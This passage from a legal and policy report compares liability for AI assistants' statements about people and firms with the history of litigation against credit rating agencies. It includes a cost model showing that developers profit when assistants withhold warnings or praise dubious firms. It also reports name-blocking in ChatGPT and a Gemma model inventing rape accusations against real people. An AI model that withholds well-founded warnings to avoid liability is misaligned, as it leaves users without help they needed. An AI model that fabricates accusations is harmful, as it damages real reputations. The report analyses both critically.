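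In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the withdrawal did not change the statute. Eightfold had moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm wrote about a month later. If the case fails in federal court only because the plaintiffs lack a concrete injury, the court would usually send it back to the California courts, where they may not need one.

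### One false claim, two readers

Suppose Daniel Marsh applies for a job as a bookkeeper. A different Daniel Marsh, in another state, was convicted of embezzlement, and software attributes the conviction to the applicant.

In one version, a curious neighbour asks a chatbot about Marsh and reads that he is an embezzler. The FCRA almost certainly does not apply, because the neighbour is not deciding whether to employ, insure or lend to Marsh, and the chatbot's company did not assemble the answer for such a purpose. Marsh has a defamation claim, but it faces all the difficulties described in earlier sections, and he would first have to find out that the conversation took place. In Europe, he could also use the GDPR to demand that the company correct the statement. He could not demand this of the neighbour, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities.

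In the other version, an employer buys a screening report from a company that searches court records, and the report mentions the conviction. Because this is a consumer report, the employer must first tell Marsh in a separate document that it will obtain one and get his written permission, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains. Before rejecting him, it must give him a copy and a summary of his rights. Marsh sees that the convicted man has a different date of birth, so he disputes the item. If the screening company matched the records by name alone, as TransUnion did, he has a strong claim that its procedures were unreasonable, and he can sue in federal court because the employer read the report.

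He would be worse off if the employer saw only a score of 1.5 out of 5. If the FCRA covers the tool, he can ask for the information in his file, but a low number doesn't show him that anything is wrong. In the EU, the 2025 ruling on automated assessments would help him more, provided the employer relied strongly on the score.

A third case, which may be the most likely, is a hiring manager typing Marsh's name into an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use output about a person for employment decisions, which supports an argument that OpenAI does not expect such use. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2013 that a background-screening company cannot escape the Act merely by saying it is not a reporting agency, but a general assistant is not sold for background checks. A federal court was also cautious about extending the Act in 2015, holding that a LinkedIn feature for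 finding an applicant's former colleagues did not produce consumer reports, according to Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a* (2015). Marsh would probably receive no notice and never learn why he didn't get the job.

### What the newer EU laws leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to reputation. Lost income and invasions of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim, and companies cannot claim at all. Calder could not recover its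 lost contracts, and the homeowner could not recover a deposit she paid to a bad roofer on an assistant's advice.

Holmen would have a claim only if the story had caused him a medically recognised illness. Even then, his claim could fail because the Directive does not treat information as a product. Under the older rules, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 against an Austrian newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip and left grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. It held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court could treat a chatbot's false sentence the same way, or as a defect in the software that wrote it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

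The EU's AI Act offers even less to someone with a damaged reputation. Under Article 85, anyone, including a company, can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products obey the rules. LG München I noted that this right is in addition to remedies under other laws. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but does not award compensation, and the Act has no general rule that an assistant's statements about people must be true. A complaint about a false scam warning would therefore have to identify a breach of some other rule.

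The Act might help Marsh more if an employer had used AI to screen him. It classes recruitment software and systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. That explanation could reveal the mistaken conviction, but he would still have to use the GDPR to correct it.

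## How have credit rating agencies and other raters been held to account?

Credit rating agencies have defended their published judgments of trustworthiness in court for decades. An agency studies a borrower, such as a company or a school district, and publishes a grade for how likely it is to repay. The top grade is Aaa at Moody's and AAA at S&P. Both scales separate "investment grade" from the riskier grades below it, which traders call junk. The borrower usually pays for the rating.

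Borrowers sue over ratings they say were too low, because a low rating makes borrowing more expensive, while investors sue over ratings they say were too high, after lending money they never got back. Calder Roofing, falsely accused of fraud, is in the borrower's position, and the homeowner who pays a deposit to a bad roofer on an assistant's recommendation is in the investor's. In the United States, borrowers have mostly lost. Investors have done better, though more through settlements than judgments.

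### Borrowers who objected to a low grade

In October 1993 a school district in Jefferson County, Colorado, issued bonds to refinance its debts at a lower interest rate. It had hired Moody's in the past but chose two other agencies this time. The sale was going well until, less than two hours in, Moody's published an article about the bonds without being asked. Moody's called the outlook for the district's debt "negative" and mentioned "ongoing financial pressures". Dow Jones reported this assessment within minutes. The district said that orders stopped, some buyers cancelled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate, which cost it $769,000. It accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors.

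A federal appeals court in Denver upheld the dismissal of the school district's suit against Moody's. The reasoning of Henry (1999), in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they cite the case as proof that ratings are opinions and therefore safe from liability. Under *Milkovich*, the Supreme Court's 1990 decision on opinion, the district had to identify something provably false that the article stated or implied. It did not dispute the two pressures Moody's had named, the state's underfunding of schools and a constitutional amendment that required voters to approve certain tax increases. It objected to the implied message that it was not creditworthy. Henry answered that two analysts with the same accurate information can disagree about the district's creditworthiness, because one gives more weight to legal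 constraints and the other to rising property values.

The court also assumed that Moody's had retaliated against the district, as the district alleged, but held that ill will does not remove an opinion's First Amendment protection.

But Henry did not accept that calling something an opinion is enough to avoid liability. He compared Moody's to a lawyer who sells opinions on who owns a piece of land, and wrote that an agency should be liable if its opinion has materially false components. If Moody's had falsely reported that the district had missed a payment, the suit would probably have survived. Henry also cited a Colorado case about a television report that called the marketing of a living-will package a "scam". The broadcaster won because the report disclosed the facts on which it based that word.

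Compuware, a software company that had paid Moody's $225,000 for its rating, lost a similar case. In 2002 Moody's learned that Compuware had sued IBM, an important partner and one of its largest customers. That August Moody's cut Compuware's rating by two steps, into junk. Compuware, which had $270 million in cash and no outstanding debt, sued for defamation and breach of contract.

Both sides accepted that a publicly traded company is a public figure, so Compuware had to prove actual malice. According to Batchelder (2007), in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, the evidence suggested there was none. Moody's had asked about the dispute with IBM and received a one-paragraph reply. It had also sent Compuware a draft of its report. Compuware's finance chief called the downgrade unjustified but asked for only one factual correction, the removal of "Tivoli" from IBM's name, which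 Moody's made. The court added that the rating itself could not be defamatory because it was a "predictive opinion" based on a subjective weighing of many factors, which no evidence could prove false.

Compuware also argued that a customer who pays for a rating is entitled to a competent one. The majority required actual malice for this claim too. It reasoned that Moody's had promised only to publish a rating, and that Compuware was really complaining of negligence and a damaged reputation. Judge Rogers dissented on this point, arguing that limits on government power belong more in tort law, where the state imposes the duties, than in contract law, where the parties choose them. His view is persuasive, because a company that spends $225,000 on an analysis presumably expects careful work, and Moody's could have written a contract that said otherwise.

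Greenmoss, the builder that won damages over a false bankruptcy report, fared better. The report could be proved false because anyone can check whether a firm has filed for bankruptcy. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion treated the report as a private matter, partly because it served only the credit-reporting firm and its business customers, who had to keep it confidential.

In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, Justice Powell's reasoning, which only two other justices joined, depended on the subject and audience of the credit report. Two more justices agreed with the result, and four dissented. Most of the nine rejected a separate rule for the press, so an AI company's rights in a libel case should not depend on whether it counts as a news organisation. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia article on the case, *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc*, instead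 describes the decision as denying First Amendment protection to distributors outside the media.

The company's size also matters. In written testimony to Congress on whether the law could regulate rating agencies, law professor Eugene Volokh (2009) noted that Greenmoss was a very small company in a small town, and that the public has much more reason to care about the finances of General Motors. Calder Roofing is small too, which strengthens its comparison with Greenmoss.

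### Investors who trusted a high grade

Investors misled by an undeserved AAA rating cannot sue for defamation, because the rating harms nobody's reputation. As Volokh told Congress, American law has historically done much more for people whose reputations are damaged by false statements than for people who lose money by relying on them. In 1921, a New York court ruled against an investor who had traded on a mistaken report from Dow Jones's news ticker.

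Investors who sue credit rating agencies usually claim fraud or negligent misrepresentation. For fraud, they must show that the agency knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. For negligent misrepresentation, carelessness is enough, but many states also require a close relationship between the agency and the investor.

The leading American case concerned Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle, meaning a company that sells short- and medium-term notes to buy longer-term assets that pay more interest. Morgan Stanley arranged the deal and hired Moody's and S&P, which gave the senior notes their highest grades in 2005. Cheyne collapsed in August 2007, and its investors lost nearly everything. They alleged that more than 55% of its portfolio had been mortgage securities.

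The investors also alleged that the agencies had helped design the vehicle. The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies' First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009) reports that the agencies received about $6 million, three times their normal fees, and that the payment depended on the notes getting the desired grades.

In September 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the fraud claims proceed. She held that ratings have less First Amendment protection when an agency gives them to "a select group of investors" than when it publishes them to the public. Martin Redish, a First Amendment scholar, disagreed. A few months earlier, Volokh had called similar reasoning by an Ohio court unsound, although he thought a rating sent to a few people under a confidentiality agreement would be closer to Greenmoss.

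Scheindlin's other ground was stronger. The investors alleged that the agencies did not believe their own ratings. Someone who says "I think these notes are safe" while believing they are unsafe has lied about what they think, which is a fact.

Three years later, in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, Scheindlin (2012) applied this reasoning to the evidence. She called ratings "fact-based opinions", because a grade tells investors that the agency has analysed data and reached a reasoned conclusion. The investors had to prove both that the agencies disbelieved the ratings and that the ratings were false or misleading. Cheyne's later collapse was not enough to prove that the ratings had been wrong when issued.

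The agencies' internal messages were better evidence. Moody's lead analyst had written that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions", and he admitted he did not know the American mortgage market in detail. His counterpart at S&P wrote that there was "no science behind" the numbers. An S&P analyst also told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", but she wrote in April 2007, long after Cheyne's launch, and it was unclear which deal she meant. Members of the rating committees testified that they had honestly believed the ratings, and Moody's lawyers dismissed the messages as "a driblet of water-cooler gossip". Scheindlin left it to a jury to decide whom to believe.

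The judge dismissed the fraud claim against Morgan Stanley, although the bank had put the ratings in its sales documents. She held that a rating belongs to the agency that issues it, so a bank that knowingly passes on a false one can at most be liable for helping the fraud. The owner of a home-repair app that shows customers answers from an AI company's model might try the same argument. The argument would be weaker for the app, because Cheyne's investors knew that the grades came from Moody's and S&P, while the app's customers may have no idea which company's model produced the answer.

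Scheindlin also allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The investors had alleged that the agencies intended a select group of qualified investors to rely on the ratings, according to Steptoe's *Judge Scheindlin Allows Negligent Misrepresentation Claim Against Rating Agencies to Proceed*. No jury heard the case. In April 2013 Morgan Stanley and the two agencies agreed to pay $225 million to settle it and a related suit, as Law360's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* reports.

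Many other American investors recovered nothing. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against Ohio public pension funds that had lost $457 million on top-rated mortgage securities. It relied partly on its *Compuware* decision that ratings are predictive opinions.

California's courts were more receptive. CalPERS, the state's public employee pension fund, had put $1.3 billion into three structured investment vehicles, including Cheyne. It sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to prove that they had lied. The agencies invoked a California statute that lets defendants get weak lawsuits over public speech dismissed early.

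In 2014 a state appeals court agreed that the statute applied, because the ratings concerned a matter of public interest, but found that CalPERS had shown a sufficient chance of winning. Predictions normally can't support such a claim, but the court applied an exception for speakers who present themselves as having special expertise that listeners reasonably rely on. It also gave weight to the fact that only a limited group of investors received the ratings. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's for $130 million in 2016.

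Australian judges went furthest in holding a rating agency to account. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created notes that in effect sold insurance against defaults by large companies and increased their bets after losses. S&P rated them AAA. Local councils in New South Wales, including Bathurst, bought them through a financial adviser and lost about 90% of their money.

In 2012, after a full trial, Justice Jayne Jagot held S&P, the bank and the adviser liable. S&P had used the bank's model and accepted the bank's 15% figure for the volatility of a key market price, though the historical figure was about 28%. She found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes a AAA. S&P had no contract with the councils and did not know who they were. But it knew the bank wanted the rating to show to investors like them, and that was enough to create a duty of care. An appeals court upheld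 the decision in 2014.

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so S&P could not use the defense that was its strongest in the United States. Its warnings that a rating is not a recommendation to buy did not protect it either, because investors can rely on a rating as a measure of risk without treating it as a recommendation.

The largest payment went to governments, after the US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 under a law against fraud that affects federally insured banks. The department argued that S&P had lied when it promised that its ratings were objective and independent of its business interests, not that particular grades were wrong. S&P replied that such promises were "puffery", vague boasting that nobody takes literally, but the judge disagreed.

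In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, nineteen states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged in a statement of facts that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models, but admitted no violation of the law. Moody's paid nearly $864 million in a similar settlement in 2017.

The opinion defence weakened in these cases because the claimants raised questions of fact rather than asking a court to decide the right grade for a bond. They asked whether the agency believed its grade, had done the analysis the grade implied, and was as independent as it claimed. The agencies' own files contained much of the evidence.

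### New duties in Washington and Brussels

From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised certain agencies, and many regulated investors could buy only securities that those agencies had rated highly enough. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. It also created an SEC office to supervise the agencies and made them disclose more about their methods and past performance.

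Congress declared in the Act that rating is fundamentally a commercial activity and that agencies should face the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts. Investors can now begin a securities fraud suit against an agency more easily, because they need only allege that it knowingly or recklessly failed to reasonably investigate the facts it relied on, or to get reasonable verification of them from an independent source.

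The Act also repealed an SEC rule that had exempted agencies from the liability that accountants and other experts face when a company quotes them in the documents for a public offering. The agencies avoided this liability by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But the SEC required ratings in the documents for bonds backed by loans, so new public issues of these bonds almost stopped. Within days the SEC's staff announced that it would not enforce the requirement, and it later extended that promise indefinitely.

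The European Union created a right to damages in 2013, when it added Article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies. Both investors and rated borrowers can use it. They must show that:

- the agency committed one of the breaches listed in an annex to the regulation
- it did so intentionally or with gross negligence
- the breach affected the rating
- the breach caused the damage

An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. A borrower cannot claim if its own inaccurate information caused the breach.

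No court appears to have awarded damages under Article 35a in the thirteen years since then. Much of the reason is probably that the listed breaches, such as conflicts of interest, poor records and failures to apply a published method, happen inside the agency, so outsiders seldom learn of them. Claimants must nevertheless give the court accurate and detailed information suggesting a breach. National law governs whatever the article leaves undefined, including gross negligence, so lawyers cannot easily predict the outcome of a claim.

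The EU's financial markets supervisor, ESMA, has been more active, because it can inspect the agencies' files. In 2019 it fined Fitch, the third of the large agencies, just over €5 million for breaching conflict-of-interest rules, but the fine did not compensate any investor.

### Whether ratings improved

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang tested the effect of Dodd-Frank in a 2015 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012 and adjusting for the companies' finances and the state of the economy. If the threat of liability had made the agencies more careful, their ratings should have better distinguished companies that later defaulted from those that did not.

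The researchers found no sign of this. Ratings fell, and the odds of a junk rating were about 1.2 times as high after the Act as before. If 40 of every 100 comparable bonds had received junk ratings before, about 44 would have afterwards. False warnings, which the researchers define as junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year, also became more common. Downgrades became less informative to investors.

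The paper's explanation is a theory in which advisers protect their reputation by shading honest advice away from the direction in which they fear looking biased. After the crisis, agencies had reason to fear accusations that they were too generous. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Under the paper's interpretation, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect in those industries.

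The study had no comparable group to measure against, because the Act applied to all the large agencies at once. The agencies had also just been badly embarrassed and might have become stricter without a new law. In a recovery, fewer weak companies fail, so more junk ratings count as false warnings even if the agencies change nothing. The study adjusts for the economy, but this may not remove all of the effect. It also covers ordinary corporate bonds, whereas the worst failures involved mortgage securities.

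In 2017 the accounting scholar Ed deHaan reached a more favourable conclusion about quality, finding that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, although investors seemed to rely on them less. Unlike the earlier study, his examined the crisis as a whole and did not try to isolate the effect of the Act. Together, the two studies make it hard to say whether the law improved or damaged ratings. But agencies could plausibly respond to lawsuits that mostly concern undeserved high grades by giving more undeserved low ones.

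### Websites, lawyers and news sites

Courts have extended the reasoning about bond ratings to scores that software produces. Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that sold advertising on highly ranked websites. In 2002 Google sharply lowered the company's PageRank, Google's measure of a website's importance, and Search King sued Google for interfering with its contracts.

A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2003, relying on the Jefferson County case. She accepted for the purposes of the decision that Google had lowered the score deliberately. But she held that the First Amendment protected the score as an opinion, even though an algorithm had calculated it. Each search engine has its own way of judging which sites matter, she reasoned, and nobody can prove that a site deserves an 8 instead of a 4.

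Lawyers lost a similar case in 2007. Avvo, a website that scored lawyers from 1 to 10, gave the Seattle defence lawyer John Henry Browne an "average" rating after taking account of a disciplinary sanction. Browne said the rating cost him clients. The judge held that no reasonable reader would take the score as a statement of fact, since Avvo had to decide how much weight to give experience, awards and discipline. He added that he wished the plaintiffs well if their suit had shown how ludicrous the rating of lawyers had become.

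Browne's sanction was real, so the case did not test a score based on an invented record.

Researchers have used NewsGuard's grades for news outlets to test AI models. The firm gives each site up to 100 points under nine published criteria, such as whether the site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Its staff write an explanation and contact the site for comment before publishing. In 2023 the publisher of Consortium News, an American website that NewsGuard had marked down for its coverage of Ukraine and other subjects, sued for defamation. The publisher objected less to the score than to the accusation that it published false content, which is easier to test. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2025.

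NewsGuard's other dispute is with the US government. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into advertising boycotts. It then approved a merger between two large advertising groups on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, prevent the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the commission in early 2026, arguing that officials were punishing it for its opinions. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not pressure private businesses into punishing speech the officials dislike. An AI company whose assistant calls some news sites unreliable could face similar pressure, and it could rely on the same decision.

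### An assistant compared with an agency

AI companies would like courts to treat their assistants' credibility judgments as they treated Moody's ratings. The comparison holds for only some features of the business.

| | Credit rating agency | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the rated borrower | Users, business customers or advertisers |
| Method | Published criteria, applied by analysts and a committee | A general description, with no fixed criteria for judging a firm |
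| Audience | The public, or a selected group of investors | One user at a time, or everyone who enters a search |
| Who relies on it | Mostly professional investors | Anyone, often with no other information |
| Record of accuracy | Published default rates for each grade | General tests, but no public record of verdicts on named firms |

Payment gave the agencies a reason to please the firms they judged. Moody's could lose Morgan Stanley's business by giving Cheyne a low grade, but no AI company loses a fee by criticising Calder. Under Volokh's analysis, a rater that takes a flat fee for a review keeps its constitutional protection, while one that takes money for a favourable review is producing advertising, which has much less protection. So far, the assistant looks better than the agency. That would change if roofers could pay to have an assistant recommend them, because the homeowner would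 then be reading an advertisement presented as advice.

The defence that a rating is an opinion protects an assistant less well, because most of what an assistant writes is not a rating. Moody's gave Compuware a grade with a published definition and a report whose facts Compuware had been able to check in advance. An assistant that calls Calder a fraud usually adds reasons, such as a conviction, a lawsuit or a lost licence, and a court can test each of them. Calder is not sent a draft, so the assistant's provider cannot point to the kind of review that did much to disprove actual malice in *Compuware*.

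An assistant's audience is harder to classify. Scheindlin gave less protection to ratings that only a select group received, and an answer to one homeowner goes to even fewer people. But the agencies had Cheyne's investors in mind, whereas an assistant is more like a newspaper because it answers anyone who asks and the homeowner can post the reply wherever she likes.

Volokh's testimony suggests a better comparison for longer conversations. He told Congress that an adviser can be liable for careless advice to a particular client, even if the advice contains no false fact, but that a newspaper columnist cannot be liable for careless advice to the public. In 2004 an Oklahoma appeals court applied this kind of professional liability to rating agencies. An AI Overview that describes Calder the same way to everyone resembles the column. An assistant that knows the homeowner's budget, reads her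 three quotes and tells her which roofer to hire acts more like an adviser. Courts have generally reserved this kind of liability for people who take on a client's affairs personally, and no American court appears to have applied it to a chatbot.

The homeowner's reliance is easier to excuse than the investors' in that she has no analysts. The agencies argued that banks and pension funds, which do employ analysts, should have done their own research, though the investors in Cheyne could reply that the manual describing its operations was secret. The homeowner can look up Calder's licence in a public register for free, and a court might expect her to. Her loss is also too small to justify the cost of an ordinary lawsuit. Sixteen institutions shared the cost of suing over Cheyne, while someone who has lost a $5,000 deposit would have to depend on a small claims court, a regulator or a class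 action.

Scheindlin's test for fraud is a further difficulty because it depends on whether the speaker believed the opinion. Moody's analysts wrote their beliefs down in emails, but no one at an AI company holds an opinion about Calder. The homeowner would have to look for a misleading statement by the company itself. If its marketing said the assistant checks every accusation against court records, and no such check existed, she could make roughly the argument that the Justice Department made against S&P. AI companies probably have most reason to study this part of the agencies' history, because the claim depends on what a company promised about its product, not on whether a machine can lie.

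Unlike AI companies, the agencies also have a record that outsiders can check. Nobody can prove that one bond deserved a different grade, but anyone can count how many bonds with the same grade defaulted. The SEC requires the agencies it recognises to publish these figures over one, three and ten years. Mortgage ratings did badly on a similar measure. The government commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 were later downgraded.

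The same test could apply to an assistant. If it described 1,000 firms as probable frauds in a year, researchers could check how many of them regulators or courts later found to have cheated their customers. The result would be less reliable than a default rate, because it is clear whether a borrower has paid, while much fraud is never discovered and many honest firms are never officially cleared. Researchers would also have to save the assistant's answers when it gave them, and repeat the test whenever its developer replaced the model.

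## What do these rules give developers reason to do?

Valentin Dimitrov and his colleagues found that American rating agencies gave more low grades after Congress made it easier for investors to sue over undeserved high ones. AI companies face the opposite pressure, because people sue them over accusations their assistants make, while a homeowner who loses a deposit because an assistant praised a bad roofer has almost no claim. A company can lower its risk by checking accusations more carefully or by making fewer, and making fewer is often cheaper.

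### A model of the decision

Suppose an assistant has found evidence that a roofing firm takes deposits and disappears, and a homeowner asks about the firm. An adverse answer would warn her against it. Looking only at money, the developer gives that answer if

g > p × s × C

Here g is what the developer gains from the answer, p is the chance that the accusation is false, s is the chance that a false accusation leads to a successful lawsuit, and C is what such a lawsuit costs the developer, including legal fees.

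Suppose, for illustration, that the answer earns the developer one cent, one false accusation in 100,000 leads to a successful suit, and such a suit costs $200,000. Then s × C is $2, and the warning pays only if p is below 0.5%, which means the developer has to be more than 99.5% sure that the firm is dishonest.

The public should accept weaker evidence. Suppose a true warning saves the homeowner $500 on average, since she might have spotted the fraud herself, and a false one costs an honest roofer $2,000 in profit. The warning does more good than harm if

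(1 − p) × $500 > p × $2,000

which is true whenever p is below 20%. The developer therefore withholds every warning whose chance of error lies between 0.5% and 20%, although people would be better off with those warnings.

The gap exists because the developer collects only one cent of the $500 that a true warning is worth. Compensating victims more fully would widen the gap. If the developer had to pay $2,000 for every false accusation, it would warn only when p was below 1 in 200,000.

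Weak enforcement gives developers reason to be too lax. If one false accusation in 10 million leads to a successful suit, s × C is two cents, and the developer profits from any accusation that is more likely true than false, even though the public's limit is a 20% chance of being false. For an ordinary person, s may well be this low, because most people never see what an assistant wrote about them.

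The comparison also includes saying nothing and praising the firm. In this example, the firm is 90% likely to be crooked and, as before, one false accusation in 100,000 leads to a suit.

| Answer | Developer's expected gain | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid this firm" | 1 cent − 20 cents = −19 cents | $450 − $200 = +$250 |
| "I can't assess this firm" | 0 | 0 |
| "This is an established firm" | +1 cent | −$450 |

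The last row assumes that misplaced praise costs the homeowner the same $500 and that nobody can sue over it. Under these assumptions, the developer does best with the answer that is worst for the public.

The model leaves out the developer's own reputation. People will stop using an assistant that never commits to a judgment, and some will leave one that sent them to a fraudster. But a homeowner who gets a vague answer seldom learns that the assistant had evidence of fraud, so the threat of losing users probably discourages withheld warnings less than ordinary mistakes.

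### Blocked names

The names that ChatGPT refused to write in 2024 fit the model fairly well. ChatGPT had said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison over a bribery affair in which he was actually the whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim, according to TechSpot. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that about a month after the threat, ChatGPT was stopping mid-answer at his name. OpenAI earns almost nothing from answers about one Australian mayor, and Hood had shown he was willing to go to court. Techdirt suggests that such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but doubts that they can last.

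404 Media tested three of the names and found that typing one anywhere in a prompt stopped ChatGPT, even mid-conversation. Willison (2024) noted that the block applied only to OpenAI's consumer apps. A business that used the same model through OpenAI's programming interface could still receive text about Hood, true or false.

Other names on the list fit less well. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no complaint and did not know why ChatGPT avoided him. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data, so the block may have been the company's way of complying. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. Much of the writing about the list is guesswork.

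### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Starbuck sued Meta for $5 million in April 2025 over its assistant's claim about the Capitol riot. They settled that August, and Meta did not disclose whether it paid him, according to Attitude, a British LGBTQ magazine.

Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck also agreed to work as a consultant with Meta's product policy team to help reduce invented claims and political bias in Meta's AI. In a joint statement, he and Meta said the company had already made "tremendous strides" on both, but gave no figures.

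The role went well beyond the harm Starbuck had sued over, because political bias concerns how the assistant should describe disputes in which he campaigns, such as those over corporate diversity programmes. LGBTQ advocacy groups criticised the appointment. In CNN's report, *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, Duffy called him an "anti-DEI agitator", which gives some idea of how far he is from a neutral expert.

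The settlement shows that C in the model can include things other than money. A company may prefer to give a claimant influence over its product rather than pay him or go through a trial. Nobody outside Meta can easily tell what, if anything, the company changed in its assistant because of the claimant's advice.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, got a result from Google without suing. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, she questioned a Google executive about Gemma, Google's family of models that developers can download. Gemma had generated text saying that Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had defended him. The executive replied that hallucinations were a known problem and that Google was working to reduce them.

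Blackburn (2025) then wrote to Google's chief executive about another answer. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a story about a state trooper and non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. She first ran in 1998, the trooper does not exist, and Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Her letter ended with the demand "Shut it down until you can control it".

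Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, hours after the senator published her letter (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Google said it did so because people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions (Outlook Business, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Accuses Model*). Developers could still use Gemma in their own software.

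Senator Blackburn's office objected in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the same model remained in hundreds of applications. The office also noted that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented it.

Daniel Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accepts that the accusation was false but disputes almost all of Senator Blackburn's other claims. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, Castro (2025) reports that only the smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, produced the false answer. Developers use models of this size to run simple tools on cheap hardware, and many of those tools need no political knowledge. The same model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic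 senators, which is good evidence against Blackburn's claim that Gemma singled out conservatives.

Castro's finding makes the accusation against Google worse in one respect, since a model that invents such stories about senators of both parties will probably invent them about other people too. But removing Gemma from AI Studio dealt with the problem only where a senator had noticed it. Gemma can't have earned Google much there, so withdrawing it was an easy decision.

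All three episodes made the news because the companies did something conspicuous. A developer that quietly improved its search after a complaint would not make the news, so these cases cannot show how common suppression is.

### Insurers leave

C also depends on whether an insurer pays it. An ordinary American business buys commercial general liability insurance, which typically covers "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The owner of the home-repair app would normally seek coverage under that policy if the app called Calder Roofing a fraud.

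Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, which writes policy forms for much of the industry. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Another removes only personal and advertising injury, so an insurer can still cover an AI-related accident while refusing to cover an AI-written libel. AI assistants fit the definition of generative AI, which covers any system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

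Berkley, a large insurer, went further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion in its policies for professional errors and company directors' liability. Under the exclusion, Berkley won't cover claims over creating or spreading content with AI, or even over failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions with state regulators by April. A review found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states by the middle of the year. These are records of filings, which allow insurers to use an exclusion but don't require them to. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply the exclusions, and that some might charge a higher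 premium instead.

Replacement cover is scarce. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed by the state) fills the gap. Testudo, a specialist firm that works with the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy that covers defamation by AI, but at first offered it only to businesses that use other companies' AI systems, not to developers who sell the technology.

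The exclusion affects the app's owner more than it affects Google, because Google can pay a $200,000 claim itself. If an insured owner pays only the first $10,000 of a claim, s × C is 10 cents, and a warning is worth giving when p is below 10%. Without insurance, the limit drops back to 0.5%, and the simplest way to stay under it is to instruct the assistant not to comment on named firms.

Insurers' fears seem to exceed their losses. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so it has its own reasons to dislike exclusions. McMullin says that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination,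 consumer protection and securities. Defamation cover may be disappearing mainly because insurers are worried about other risks.

### The rules developers publish

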